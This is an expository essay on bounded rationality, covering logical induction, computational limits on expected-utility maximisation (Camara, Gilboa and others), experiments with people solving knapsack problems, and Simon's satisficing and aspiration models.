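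Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) point out in *Logical Induction* that "1 + 1 = 2" then implies that the digit is a 7, as it implies every mathematical truth. A statement must be at least as probable as any statement that implies it, so anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must also be certain that the digit is a 7.

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) gives a version of Savage's bet with definite payoffs. One option pays 1 if the 10^100th binary digit of π is 1, and nothing otherwise. The other pays 0.6 for certain. Calculating the digit is probably infeasible, and an agent who can only guess should surely value the first option at 0.5 and take the 0.6, but the standard theory can't justify that choice.

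The usual argument for obeying the laws of probability doesn't help her either. It relies on Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss. Suppose she charges 10 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if *φ* is true. Since *φ* is true, she is certain to lose 90 cents, and a bookmaker who has calculated the digit can exploit her. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) follows the philosopher Ellery Eells in concluding that only a logically omniscient agent could avoid every loss of this kind.

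### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require only that a reasoner be protected against bookmakers who also have limited computing power. They treat the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market.

- Each day, the reasoner sets a price between 0 and 1 for every statement in a formal language. A share in a statement is worth $1 if it is true and nothing if it is false.
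- Meanwhile, a slow process, such as a theorem prover, publishes more proven statements each day.
- A trader is a strategy for buying and selling shares at the reasoner's prices. It is efficient if it can work out its orders for day *n* in a time polynomial in *n*.
- A trader exploits the prices if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses do not. What counts as possible on a given day is whatever the statements published so far haven't ruled out.

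A reasoner meets the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits its prices. Garrabrant and colleagues call such a reasoner a logical inductor and prove that a program can be one.

The main guarantee is that a logical inductor learns patterns before the proofs arrive. Suppose a fast program produces one theorem a day, and each takes years to prove. The price of the *n*th theorem on day *n* must approach 1. If it kept falling back to 0.9, a trader could make 10 cents each time by buying a share and waiting for the proof. For a similar reason, if no efficient method can predict the digits of π, the price of "the *n*th digit is a 7" approaches 0.1. Each statement's price also settles over time, and the final prices obey the laws of probability.

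Even statements about the prices themselves cause no contradiction. For example, the statement "the price of this statement today is below 0.5" is true if its price is below 0.5, which makes the price too low, and false otherwise, which makes the price too high. A logical inductor that faces a new version of this statement every day sets prices that approach 0.5. This works because the definition requires a trader's orders to change smoothly with the price, so no trader can react to arbitrarily small differences around 0.5.

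Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". It uses its resources inefficiently and does not select which questions to work on, and nobody has good bounds on how fast its prices improve.

### Hypotheses that keep their promises

An agent might try to calculate expected utilities with a logical inductor's probabilities. But it would need to know what would happen if it took options it is nearly certain to refuse, which brings back the $5 and $10 problem. Choosing at random some of the time would avoid this problem, but Oesterheld and colleagues don't want a theory of rationality to require randomising.

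They define rationality over an endless series of decisions. At each one, the agent picks from a finite set of options, estimates the reward it will get, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It never finds out what rewards the other options would have given. A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option for each decision and promises a reward. The agent is rational, relative to a given set of hypotheses, if it meets the following conditions.

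1. In the long run, its estimates are not higher than its rewards on average.
2. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must test it infinitely often by taking the option it recommends.
3. The agent keeps a record of each hypothesis it tests, adding up the rewards minus the promises. It may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if this total falls without limit.

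If following a hypothesis earns as much as the hypothesis predicts, an agent that meets these conditions must raise its own estimates to match. By the first condition, it must then earn that much.

The bet on π shows how the conditions work together. Suppose the agent bets on a new digit each time, and the sure payment alternates between 0.6 and 0.3. One hypothesis recommends the sure payment and promises exactly that amount. The promise is always met, so from some point on the agent's estimate can't be lower than the sure payment. Another hypothesis recommends betting on the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, tests of this hypothesis pay 0.5 on average, and its record rises by about 0.01 per test. So from some point on the estimate must also stay at 0.49 or above. The same argument works for 0.499 and any other promise below 0.5.

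The agent's estimates must therefore average at least (0.6 + 0.5)/2 = 0.55 in the long run, and so must its rewards. It would average only 0.45 by always taking the sure payment and 0.5 by always betting on the digit. To average 0.55, it must take the sure payment when that payment is 0.6 and bet on the digit when the payment is 0.3, in all but a vanishing share of decisions.

Oesterheld and colleagues also show how to build such an agent. At each decision, the agent holds an auction in which each hypothesis bids the reward it promises or its current wealth, whichever is lower. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the reward. A hypothesis that promises 0.9 and earns 0.5 loses 0.4 whenever it wins, so it soon has nothing to bid. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance every round, such as 1/(*n* × *i*²) for hypothesis *i* in round *n*. Each hypothesis's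 allowance adds up to infinity over time, so none is shut out for good. But the total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, so the agent can't go on overestimating its rewards.

The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it covers. It can't cover every hypothesis as powerful as itself, because one of them could predict which option the agent will choose and predict a reward of 1 for a different one. The agent would never test that hypothesis.

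### Lotteries and games

Suppose one option in each decision is a lottery, and the agent can efficiently identify it and calculate its expected reward. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the agent's average reward in the long run is at least the average expected reward of those lotteries. If all the options are such lotteries, the agent learns to choose the best one. A similar theorem covers sequences that are not random but that the agent can't predict, such as the digits of π. The agent therefore learns to maximise expected utility where it can, without an axiom that requires it.

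The theory also applies when the rewards depend on a prediction of the agent. Suppose one option gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives 1 if the agent's program would choose the first option and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent that always picks the better option can't exist here, because whichever option it knew it would take, the other would be better. An agent that learns from tests finds that it gets 0 whenever it takes the second option, and settles on the first.

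Games between two such agents can turn out in many ways. Each player's long-run average payoff is at least the most it could guarantee with a single fixed move. For any pattern of play that gives both players more than that, some pair of these agents will settle arbitrarily close to it.

In one Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Defecting guarantees a player at least 0.2, so two agents can settle close to permanent cooperation. They can also settle close to cooperating together half the time and defecting together the other half, which gives each 0.4.

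Oesterheld and colleagues count the possibility of cooperation as an attraction of the theory, since each agent cares only about its current reward. But their proof builds the two agents as a pair with a shared randomised schedule, so that each tests the advice to defect only in rounds when the other defects too. A hypothesis that predicts a reward of 1 for defecting therefore earns 0.2 and loses credit, although it would have been right in almost any other round. Two agents built separately would have no such schedule, and the theorem doesn't establish whether they would cooperate.

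### The long run and the next decision

These guarantees barely constrain any single decision. A logical inductor would still be one if we changed its prices on the first billion days. An agent that gets no reward in its first million decisions, when it could have had 0.6 each time, loses only 0.0006 per decision averaged over a billion decisions. Oesterheld and colleagues accept this. They argue that no theory could in practice give the odds for a bet on an unproven conjecture, and that a rational agent need not treat the digits of π as fair coin flips from the start. Solomonoff's mixture does have a finite guarantee, the 20-bit limit, but it covers predictions and not choices, and no program can compute the mixture.

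Long-run guarantees are more useful to an agent that faces many similar decisions and sees the results quickly, such as a trader or a chess player. Someone choosing a career makes that choice only a few times and may never follow the same advice twice. Even for the trader or chess player, the theorems don't show how many decisions it will take to learn.

Testing can also be dangerous. Suppose a hypothesis keeps predicting that a forager will get more from eating an unfamiliar mushroom than she expects from her other food. To be justified in rejecting the hypothesis each time, she has to keep testing it by eating the mushroom. The theorems assume that there is always another decision, so they don't cover the case in which the first mushroom kills her.

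## How hard it is to compute the best choice

Even an agent with a single utility function and an accurate model of its world has to find its best option, and the number of options grows quickly with the number of choices. Someone who faces 50 two-way choices has 2^50, or about 10^15, possible combinations. Brute force, evaluating every combination and keeping the best, would take about 13 days at a billion combinations per second. For 100 two-way choices, it would take about 40 trillion years.

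But a problem with many combinations can still be easy. If the value of each choice doesn't depend on the others, the agent can make the 50 choices one at a time and evaluate only 100 alternatives. Computer scientists therefore measure difficulty by how fast the running time of the best method grows as the problem gets larger.

### Classes of difficulty

A method runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, the length of the problem's description. For example, a method that takes *n*² steps takes four times as long when *n* doubles. Brute force takes twice as long with every two-way choice we add, so it isn't polynomial. A problem is tractable if some polynomial-time method solves every instance of it, and P is the class of tractable yes-or-no problems.

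NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. For example, a courier might ask whether any selection of parcels weighs at most 500 kg and earns at least £1,000. Anyone can check a proposed selection by adding up the parcels' weights and fees, but finding one that meets both conditions may take a long search. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would give one for every problem in NP. An NP-hard problem that also belongs to NP is NP-complete.

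Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem or proved that none exists. The conjecture that none exists is called P ≠ NP. *Computationally Tractable Choice* (Camara, 2021) cites a 2018 poll in which 88% of theoretical computer scientists believed it. Theorists usually show that a new problem is NP-hard by a reduction, a fast procedure for turning any instance of a known NP-hard problem into an instance of the new one. A fast method for the new problem would then solve the old one quickly too.

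Some problems are harder still because they are undecidable, meaning that no program answers every instance correctly, however long it runs. The standard example is determining whether a given program will ever halt.

### Planning and updating beliefs

A technician looks after a machine for 20 days. The machine has 100 possible conditions, and each day she either services it or leaves it alone. If she can see its condition, she can plan backwards. She works out the better action for each condition on the last day, uses those values to do the same for the day before, and so on. The finished table has 20 × 100 = 2,000 entries. This kind of planning is tractable if the computation is measured against the length of a description that lists every condition. But a machine with 30 parts, each either sound or worn, has 2^30 conditions, so its table would have more than 21 billion entries.

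Planning is much harder if she sees only whether each day's output passes inspection. Her best action may then depend on everything she has seen so far, so a full plan must cover about a million (2^20 − 1) possible records of passes and failures. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning with partial observation is PSPACE-complete when the number of steps is fixed in advance and no larger than the number of states. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of those that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. They are at least as hard as every problem in NP, and most theorists think they are harder.

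If there is no last day, the problem becomes undecidable. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that no program can always determine whether some plan has more than a given probability of success. The exact problem remains undecidable even if later rewards count for less, but the technician can then get within any chosen margin of the best plan by ignoring everything after a distant enough date.

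Working out the probabilities can also be hard. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that calculating a probability in a belief network, a diagram of which variables directly influence which, is NP-hard. To see why, suppose that each of 50 statements independently has a one-half chance of being true, and we want the probability that a complicated formula built from them is true. That probability is above zero exactly when some assignment of true and false to the statements satisfies the formula, and finding out whether such an assignment exists is NP-hard in general.

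Approximating probabilities doesn't always help. An estimate of 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.5, but Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that guaranteeing any smaller fixed error in a Bayesian network is NP-hard when the agent has to take evidence into account. An agent with no evidence could simulate the network many times and count how often an event occurs. But if it has observed something improbable, it has to discard nearly all the simulations because they contradict the observation. *Uncertainty and computational complexity* (Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski, 2018) concludes that Savage's theory is intractable in its treatment of both beliefs and choice.

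### Shopping on a budget

A decision can be hard even when nothing is uncertain. *The complexity of the consumer problem* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler, 2021) describes a man called John who spends a little over $3 every morning on coffee and a newspaper. He dislikes public transport but thinks he can't afford a car. His friend Mary points out that he could cover the $99 monthly loan payment on a small car if he gave up the coffee and newspaper, and he does so. John already knew about the loan and wanted a car, but he had never considered that combination of purchases, so he can't have been maximising his utility over everything he could afford.

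Gilboa and his co-authors argue that more care wouldn't have protected John from mistakes of this kind. In their simplest model, a shopper wants a set of features, such as phone calls, email and music, and each product on sale has some of them. Deciding whether she can get all the features within her budget is NP-complete. They prove that the problem is also NP-complete for a more standard consumer, who buys whole units of each good and whose utility function is an arithmetic formula.

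How hard it is to compute the best choice depends on how the utility function is written down. Given a list of every bundle of products and its utility, a computer could find the best affordable bundle in one pass, in time proportional to the length of the list. But the list would be astronomically long, and Gilboa and colleagues find it more plausible that people work out a bundle's value from the features of its products. A utility function written in terms of those features can be short enough to store and still be hard to maximise.

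A shopper who can't find the best bundle can still easily tell whether a neighbour's purchases would suit her better than her own. Gilboa and his co-authors therefore expect households to imitate one another even when they face no uncertainty and don't care how they compare with others.

### Many decisions under uncertainty

A budget makes choices depend on one another, because money spent on one good isn't available for another. Uncertainty can have the same effect even without a budget. In Camara's model, an agent makes *n* decisions, such as whether to buy each of *n* assets.

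- Each decision offers a few options, and the agent may combine them freely. The set of all combinations is a product menu.
- One random draw determines what every option pays. Each pays a number between 0 and 1.
- A choice rule specifies what the agent would choose from every product menu, and from every pair of complete combinations.
- The rule is rational if there is a continuous utility function whose expected value it always maximises.
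- The rule is tractable if a program can produce its choices in a time polynomial in the length of the menu's description. With 50 two-way decisions, the description lists only 100 options, although there are 2^50 combinations.

"Rational" here means that an agent chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. Bossaerts and colleagues point out that this as-if claim doesn't justify ignoring computation, though defenders of expected utility theory often use it that way. If an agent's choices always fit a formula that is intractable to maximise, the agent has somehow solved an intractable problem.

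Requiring choices to be tractable to compute restricts an agent's whole rule for choosing from menus, but not its choice from any single menu, because a program can always memorise the best answers for a finite number of menus.

Camara's first theorem covers symmetric preferences, where the agent doesn't care which decision yields which amount. An investor who cares only about her total income has symmetric preferences. If P ≠ NP, any rule that is rational, tractable and symmetric must maximise an additively separable utility function, which is a sum of separate functions, one for each decision. An agent with such a function can make each decision in isolation, which economists call narrow choice bracketing. Conversely, if a utility function is additively separable and easy to compute, maximising it on product menus is tractable.

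This restriction means that an investor who cares only about her total income must be indifferent to risk, because each extra pound must add the same amount to her utility. If she would rather have a certain £50 than an even chance of £100, she can't maximise her expected utility on every product menu in polynomial time.

### Why interacting choices are hard

Risk matters because it makes the value of an option depend on when the other options succeed. Suppose a shopper can eat only one piece of fruit before the rest spoils, so her utility is 1 if she gets any fruit and 0 otherwise. A single coin will be tossed, and for each of two fruits she chooses whether to receive it on heads or on tails. She should choose heads for one and tails for the other, which guarantees her a fruit. If she considers each fruit separately, heads and tails look equally good, so she may choose heads for both and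 get no fruit half the time.

With many fruits and a more complicated draw, this becomes as hard as a known NP-hard problem called MAX 2-SAT. Each instance is a list of clauses, and each clause joins two statements with "or". The task is to decide which statements are true so that as many clauses as possible are true. For example:

1. *a* or *b*
2. not-*a* or *b*
3. not-*a* or not-*b*

Camara's proof turns the list into a menu. Each clause becomes a ticket, and the random draw picks one of the three tickets with equal probability. The shopper first chooses between "*a* is true" and "*a* is false". The first option delivers a fruit on ticket 1, because clause 1 contains *a*, and the second delivers one on tickets 2 and 3. She then chooses between "*b* is true", which delivers a fruit on tickets 1 and 2, and "*b* is false", which delivers one on ticket 3.

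She gets a fruit exactly when her choices make the clause on the ticket true, so her expected utility is the share of clauses she makes true. Choosing "*a* is false" and "*b* is true" gives her a fruit on every ticket, and each of the other three combinations gives her a fruit on 2/3 of the tickets. A fast method for finding the best combination on every such menu would therefore solve MAX 2-SAT.

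This menu doesn't work for every utility function. If utility is the square of the total, two fruits on one ticket are worth four times as much as one, so a clause with two true parts would count for more than a clause with one. Camara fixes this by splitting each ticket into three equally likely parts, one for each way the clause can be true: both statements true, only the first, or only the second. An option pays √(2/3) in the "both" part and 1 in the other parts, but only where it agrees with what that part assumes about its statement. The expected utility on that ticket is then:

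Both true: [(2√(2/3))² + 1² + 1²] / 3 = 14/9

One true: [(√(2/3))² + 2² + 0²] / 3 = 14/9

Neither true: [0² + 1² + 1²] / 3 = 2/3

Every true clause is now worth the same amount, which is more than a false clause is worth. The full proof constructs a suitable menu for every symmetric utility function that isn't additively separable. It uses either MAX 2-SAT or the equally hard problem of making as few clauses true as possible.

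### Preferences that aren't symmetric

Most people's preferences aren't symmetric, and some interactions between decisions don't make the best choice hard to compute. Someone who is choosing a city may value snow boots more in Chicago and petrol more in Los Angeles. Suppose she has 5 cities to choose from and 49 products to accept or reject, and each product's value depends on the city but not on the other products. For each city, she can decide on each product separately, which takes 5 × 49 × 2 = 490 evaluations in total. She then compares the five resulting plans. Evaluating every combination of city and products would take 5 × 2^49, or about 3 × 10^15, evaluations.

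Camara calls methods of this kind dynamic choice bracketing. To describe when they work, he draws a graph with a dot for each decision and a line between any two decisions whose contributions to utility can't be separated. The graph's Hadwiger number is the largest number of dots, each joined to every other, that can be left after deleting dots and merging connected ones. A utility function is Hadwiger separable if this number grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of decisions.

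His second theorem assumes a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP and states that a rational and tractable choice rule must maximise a Hadwiger separable function. The third states that maximising such a function on product menus is tractable if the function itself is easy to compute. Both theorems allow the agent some preparation for menus of a given length.

The logarithm allows small groups of decisions to interact. If 1,000 two-way decisions fall into 100 groups of 10, and only decisions in the same group interact, the agent can try every combination within each group, which takes 100 × 2^10 = 102,400 evaluations. With symmetric preferences, either every pair of decisions interacts or none does, so Hadwiger separability reduces to additive separability.

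### Doing better by breaking the axioms

An agent whose true objective isn't separable could choose as if it had some other, separable utility function. Its choices would then be tractable and satisfy the axioms, but Camara's fourth theorem implies that choosing this way can be disastrous.

Suppose an agent's objective is the square root of its total payoff, √(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + …). It makes 98 decisions, and a single random draw picks one of 100 equally likely tickets. In each decision, the agent can choose a spread option or a clustered one. The spread option in decision *n* pays 1 only if ticket *n* is drawn. Every clustered option pays 1 only if ticket 99 or 100 is drawn.

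An agent that considers each decision separately sees a 2% chance of winning 1 against a 1% chance, so it takes the clustered option every time. It then wins 98 on two tickets and nothing on the rest:

All clustered: 0.02 × √98 ≈ 0.198

All spread: 0.98 × √1 = 0.98

The gap widens as the number of decisions grows. With 9,998 decisions and 10,000 tickets, making each decision separately yields about 0.02, while choosing the spread option every time yields 0.9998.

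More complicated separable functions don't avoid the problem. If an agent's choices are rational and tractable, its utility function must be Hadwiger separable, so its graph has relatively few lines. Camara shows that such a graph must contain a large set of decisions with no lines between them, and he builds the bad menu from that set. For this objective and many others, no rational and tractable rule can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible result as the number of decisions grows. The theorem assumes a conjecture somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP.

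A simple greedy rule does much better. It takes the decisions in order and picks the option that adds most to the objective given its earlier choices, as if later decisions would add nothing. In the first decision, it takes the clustered option, which adds 0.02, while the spread option would add 0.01. In the second, another clustered option would add only 0.02 × (√2 − 1), or about 0.008, so it takes the spread option, which adds 0.01. It takes the spread option in every remaining decision too, and ends up with 0.02 + 97 × 0.01 = 0.99, the best possible result on this menu.

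The greedy rule isn't always optimal, but it achieves at least half the optimal value if the objective never falls as payoffs rise and has diminishing returns. At each decision, the option it takes adds at least as much as the best plan's option would have added at that point, and because of diminishing returns, the best plan's option would add no more later. Adding the whole best plan to the greedy plan would therefore at most double the greedy plan's value, and the best plan alone is worth no more than the two combined.

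The greedy rule violates the continuity axiom of expected utility theory because it gives earlier decisions absolute priority. It ranks a payoff of 1 in the first decision above a payoff of 1 in the second, and both above no payoff. Continuity requires some gamble between the best and worst of these outcomes to be exactly as good as the middle one. But under the greedy rule, a gamble with any chance of the first payoff, however small, is better than getting the second for certain, and a gamble with no chance of it is worse.

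Camara concludes that, for many objectives, a choice rule can have any two of the following properties but not all three: it satisfies the axioms, it is tractable, and it guarantees a reasonable share of the best result.

The third property depends on where we put the zero of the utility scale, and that choice is normally arbitrary. In the example, the separable agent gets 20% of the optimum. If we add 10 to every utility, it gets 10.198 out of 10.99, or 93%, although the decision is the same. Camara fixes the zero at the outcome in which nothing pays, which is natural for profits but less so for other goals.

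He has a partial answer that avoids the issue. An agent can work out what the separable rule and the greedy rule would each choose, then take whichever option is better by its true objective. This combined rule is tractable if the objective is easy to compute. Wherever the zero is, the combined rule is never worse than the separable rule and is sometimes better, but it still violates the axioms. An agent that cares about results therefore has a reason to violate the axioms, at least if it might face menus like these.

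### People packing knapsacks

Psychologists and economists have used experiments to test whether people run into these limits, mostly with the knapsack problem. Each item has a value and a weight, and the task is to pack the most valuable set within a weight limit. Finding the best set is NP-hard.

An obvious way to fill a knapsack is to pack items in order of value per unit of weight. Bossaerts and colleagues give an example with 10 items and a weight limit of 265. This method packs five items worth 322 and leaves 42 units of capacity unused, because the lightest remaining item weighs 43. The best set has three items that weigh exactly 265 and are worth 375. Trying full knapsacks at random isn't a good alternative. There are only 82 of them, but if each is equally likely on every try, 82 tries have only about a 63% chance of finding the best one.

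In *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, Murawski and Bossaerts (2016) gave 20 people eight knapsack problems. Participants had two attempts at each problem, with up to four minutes per attempt, and earned more the closer they came to the best possible value. They found the best set in 37.4% of attempts, whereas random search would have found it in about 10%.

In some problems, adding items in order of value per unit of weight fills the knapsack correctly only after a person has chosen some items by trying every combination. The researchers measured each problem's difficulty by the number of items that must be chosen this way. About 77% of participants found the best set when this number was 0, and about 7% did when it was 4. An earlier study of 124 people with the same problems had found a similar pattern, so the result doesn't depend only on this study's small sample.

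Participants tended to start with items that had a high value for their weight and then look for improvements. Many seemed not to know when they had found the best set. Of those who found it on their first attempt, 31.2% failed to find it on their second.

As Murawski and Bossaerts argue, these results are evidence against the assumption that people always optimise. But the participants' knapsacks were worth 97.4% of the maximum on average, compared with 85.3% for randomly filled ones. Bossaerts and his co-authors argue that approximating the best choice is often intractable too. That is true of many problems, but not of the knapsack problem, for which known polynomial-time methods come within any fixed percentage of the best value. So the experiments show that people miss the optimum in hard cases, but not that they lose much value by missing it.

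They also don't show that people's preferences are incomplete, although both papers suggest they do. Bossaerts and his co-authors argue that nobody could make all the comparisons that completeness requires, since even ten goods give 523,776 pairs of bundles. But a participant, like the tenant with her flats, needs only a method for comparing any two knapsacks, and she can do that by adding up the values in each. She just doesn't have a fast way to find the best knapsack.

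### Hard cases and ordinary ones

Camara argues in *Tractable Choice* (2023) that theorems about computer programs can apply to people even if people aren't programs. It would be an extraordinary discovery if someone could always choose the best combination from the paper's menus, because we could then turn any instance of MAX 2-SAT into a menu, show it to her, and read the solution off her choice.

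The objection that these are worst-case results is harder to dismiss. A problem counts as intractable if every method is slow on some instances, even if those instances are rare. Camara describes a method that takes a minute on 99% of inputs and a year on the remaining 1%. A sensible person would stop after a minute and accept a less than optimal choice in the rare hard cases. Camara replies that this rule is tractable but doesn't meet the usual definition of rationality, which requires the best choice every time. He therefore thinks we should change the definition of rationality and keep the definition of tractability.

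That reply is correct, but an agent might still maximise expected utility on nearly every menu it meets. The theorems also concern what happens as problems grow, while many decisions are small. Ten two-way choices have only 1,024 combinations, which a computer can check instantly.

Little is known about how common hard cases are in daily life. Bossaerts and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that many of the real cases researchers have examined were highly complex. *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance* (Franco, Doroc and colleagues, 2022) compared three kinds of yes-or-no problem. Participants were right 85% of the time when deciding whether a short enough route connected 20 cities, 87% when deciding whether some setting of five switches would turn on every light in a display, and 83% when deciding whether a valuable enough set of six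 items would fit in a knapsack.

For random problems of each kind, the answer is almost always yes when the constraints are very loose and almost always no when they are very tight. Computers take longest on the problems in between, where the two answers are about equally likely. People were also less accurate on these problems in all three tasks, so the difficulty isn't confined to rare worst cases. But the results also imply that loosely and tightly constrained problems are easier, and the study doesn't establish which kind people usually face outside the laboratory.

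Camara reports that Federico Echenique, Daniel Golovin and Adam Wierman proved in 2011 that if a finite record of someone's purchases fits any utility function, it also fits one that she could maximise in polynomial time. Purchases alone therefore can't show that her utility function is hard to maximise. This is consistent with the consumer problem being hard, because Gilboa and his co-authors fix the utility function first, whereas Echenique and his co-authors look for an easy one after seeing the data.

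Choices under risk reveal more about the fruit shopper's utility function. Suppose she strictly prefers a coin flip that gives her one fruit on heads and another on tails to one that gives her both on heads and nothing on tails. Her utility function can't be additively separable, because such a function would rate the two gambles equally. If her preferences are also symmetric and P ≠ NP, she can't maximise her expected utility on every menu in polynomial time.

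## Satisficing: stopping at good enough

An agent that can't find its best option in time can look for one that is good enough. Herbert Simon called this satisficing and set out an exact model of it in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*.

### Simon's model

In the simplest version of Simon's model, every outcome has a payoff of 1 if it is satisfactory and 0 if it isn't. The agent then does the following:

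1. It finds a set of outcomes that are all satisfactory.
2. It examines its options one at a time, looking for one whose possible outcomes all belong to that set.
3. It takes the first such option it finds.

The line between satisfactory and unsatisfactory is the agent's aspiration level. Simon gives the example of a man selling his house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. To apply the rule, he has to judge which outcomes are possible, but not how probable they are. But the rule is so cautious that it rejects an option with a 99% chance of an excellent outcome if the remaining 1% is unsatisfactory.

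The seller would surely prefer $25,000 to $16,000, though both have a payoff of 1. Simon gave two answers to this objection. The seller may receive offers one at a time and have to accept or reject each before he sees the next, so he never chooses between those two prices. Or extra money above a certain price may matter so much less to him that two payoff values are a fair approximation.

A satisfactory option may not exist, so Simon let the aspiration level rise when the agent finds satisfactory options easily and fall when it has trouble finding them. The agent can also look for new options. Simon gave students and friends a problem in which the payoff depended heavily on an event whose probability they couldn't calculate. Many were reluctant to choose from the options he allowed, and tried to invent others that depended less on the event.

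In *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956), Simon asked how simple an organism's way of choosing could be. He imagined a creature that needs only food, which lies in small heaps scattered over a bare surface. The creature wanders at random until it sees a heap, then goes there and eats, without comparing heaps or planning a route. If it has time to spare, it rests.

Suppose the creature moves between points, each of which leads to 10 others, and 1 point in 10,000 has food. If it can see three moves ahead, each move brings 10^3 = 1,000 new points into view. If it can make 100 moves before it is too late to reach any food it sees, its chance of starving before the next meal is 0.9999^100,000, or about 1 in 22,000. If food were ten times rarer, or if the creature could see only two moves ahead, the chance would be about 37%. How well the rule works therefore depends on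 how far the creature can see and how much food there is. *Simon's satisficing forager model on a lattice* simulates a loose version of this model and also shows that vision is important when resources are rare.

### Satisficing and optimal stopping

The best policy in many search problems is also to accept the first offer above a certain level, which economists call the reservation value. But an optimal searcher calculates this level from the cost of searching and the probabilities of different offers.

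Suppose each offer is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, each draw costs *c*, and the agent may draw as often as it likes. If its best offer so far is *x*, another draw has a 1 − *x* chance of beating it, and the average improvement when it does is (1 − *x*)/2. The expected gain from another draw is therefore (1 − *x*)²/2. The gain equals the cost when *x* is 1 − √(2*c*). This is the reservation value, and the agent should stop once it has an offer at least that high. If *c* is 0.02, the reservation value is 0.8.

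A satisficer with an aspiration level of 0.8 acts exactly the same way, without needing to know the probabilities that justify that level. But it could equally have started with a different level.

| Aspiration level | Average offer accepted | Average number of draws | Average result after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 2 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 5 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 10 | 0.75 |
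| 0.99 | 0.995 | 100 | −1.005 |

Any aspiration level between 0.5 and 0.9 comes within 0.09 of the best result, so the satisficer doesn't have to set its level very accurately. Aiming much too high is worse than taking the first offer. If offers never exceed 0.7, an agent that aims for 0.8 will search forever unless it lowers its aspiration level.

An optimal searcher's level can fall too, but it falls because he expects less from waiting when fewer offers remain. In an appendix, Simon worked out the best acceptance prices for a seller who knows the probabilities. Each day's price should equal what he expects to get if he keeps the house that day and chooses optimally afterwards. Suppose he has three days, must sell on the third, and gets one offer a day, equally likely to be anything from $10,000 to $20,000. On the third day he expects $15,000, so he should accept $15,000 or more on the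 second. He then has an even chance of selling on the second day, for $17,500 on average, and an even chance of waiting until the third, when he expects $15,000. He should therefore accept no less than the average of the two, $16,250, on the first day.

This seller lowers his price because he has fewer chances left. Simon's satisficing seller starts with a high price and adjusts it in response to the offers he gets, without calculating probabilities.

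Callebaut (2007), in *Herbert Simon's Silent Revolution*, rejects the common argument that bounded rationality is "just a minor tweak" on optimal search theory because satisficing is just a search that takes the costs of computation into account. Simon had already explained what was wrong with this argument. If an agent could measure its payoffs and search costs on one scale, it could calculate how long to search. But in general it doesn't know these costs, and working them out would be another hard problem.

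### When good enough is hard to find

Setting a standard doesn't always make a problem easier. *Foundations of Boundedly Rational Choice and Satisficing Decisions* (Velupillai, 2010) argues that satisficing is the general case of rational choice and maximising a special case, and treats satisficing as a yes-or-no problem. The courier's question of whether any light enough selection of parcels earns at least £1,000 is a problem of this kind, and it is NP-complete.

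An agent with a quick method for answering such questions at every standard could also use it to find the maximum. If the fees are in whole pounds and add up to at most £1,023, the courier can find the highest possible earnings with ten questions, halving the range each time. So satisficing reliably saves work only if the standard is low enough, or if the agent lowers it when the search takes too long. In a letter that Velupillai quotes, Simon wrote that people spend most of their lives making decisions too complex to handle exactly. He listed "floating aspiration levels" among the devices they use to reach good enough decisions.

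### Goals that can't be traded off

Simon also applied his model to options with several features. Someone choosing between jobs can set aspiration levels for salary, climate and prestige, and accept any job that meets all three. The tenant comparing flats with 20 features would need only 20 aspiration levels, whereas Keeney and Raiffa's formula needs 80 numbers. She would not have to decide how much extra rent a quieter street is worth.

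She would still need a way to adjust the levels if no flat met them all, or if many did. The economists Heinz Sauermann and Reinhard Selten proposed one in 1962, which Selten later developed as aspiration adaptation theory. In *Modeling Agents through Bounded Rationality Theories*, Rosenfeld and Kraus explain that the theory is meant for agents who can't combine their goals into a single utility function. Such an agent ranks its goals by urgency and sets an aspiration level for each. If it can meet all the levels at once, it raises the level of the most urgent goal that it can raise. If it can't, it lowers one, following a set order of priority.

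Suppose a café owner wants profit and free time, but can't say how much profit a day off is worth. She currently aims for £500 a week and one day off. At most, she could manage £600 with one day off or £500 with two. If profit is more urgent to her, she raises that goal first and ends up with £600 and one day off. If free time is more urgent, she ends up with £500 and two days off. Either way, she can't improve on one goal without giving up some of the other. Which goal is more urgent determines where she stops, but it doesn't commit her to thinking one result is better overall. The graduate who can't rank law against the clarinet could choose between them in a similar way.

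Rosenfeld and Kraus looked for this kind of reasoning in more than a hundred programs written by computer science students. The students had two weeks to write a program that solved an optimisation problem, then another week to improve it after learning how it compared with the others. Their grades depended on how well their programs performed.

In one problem, the program visits shops to buy a television. Prices are normally distributed with a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 200, and each visit costs 15. The best policy is to buy at the first price of 789 or less, however many shops remain. In the other problem, a monopolist sets the price and quality of a product for 50 periods without knowing two numbers that affect its profit. The best policy is to work out both numbers from the first two periods and then look up the answers in a table prepared in advance.

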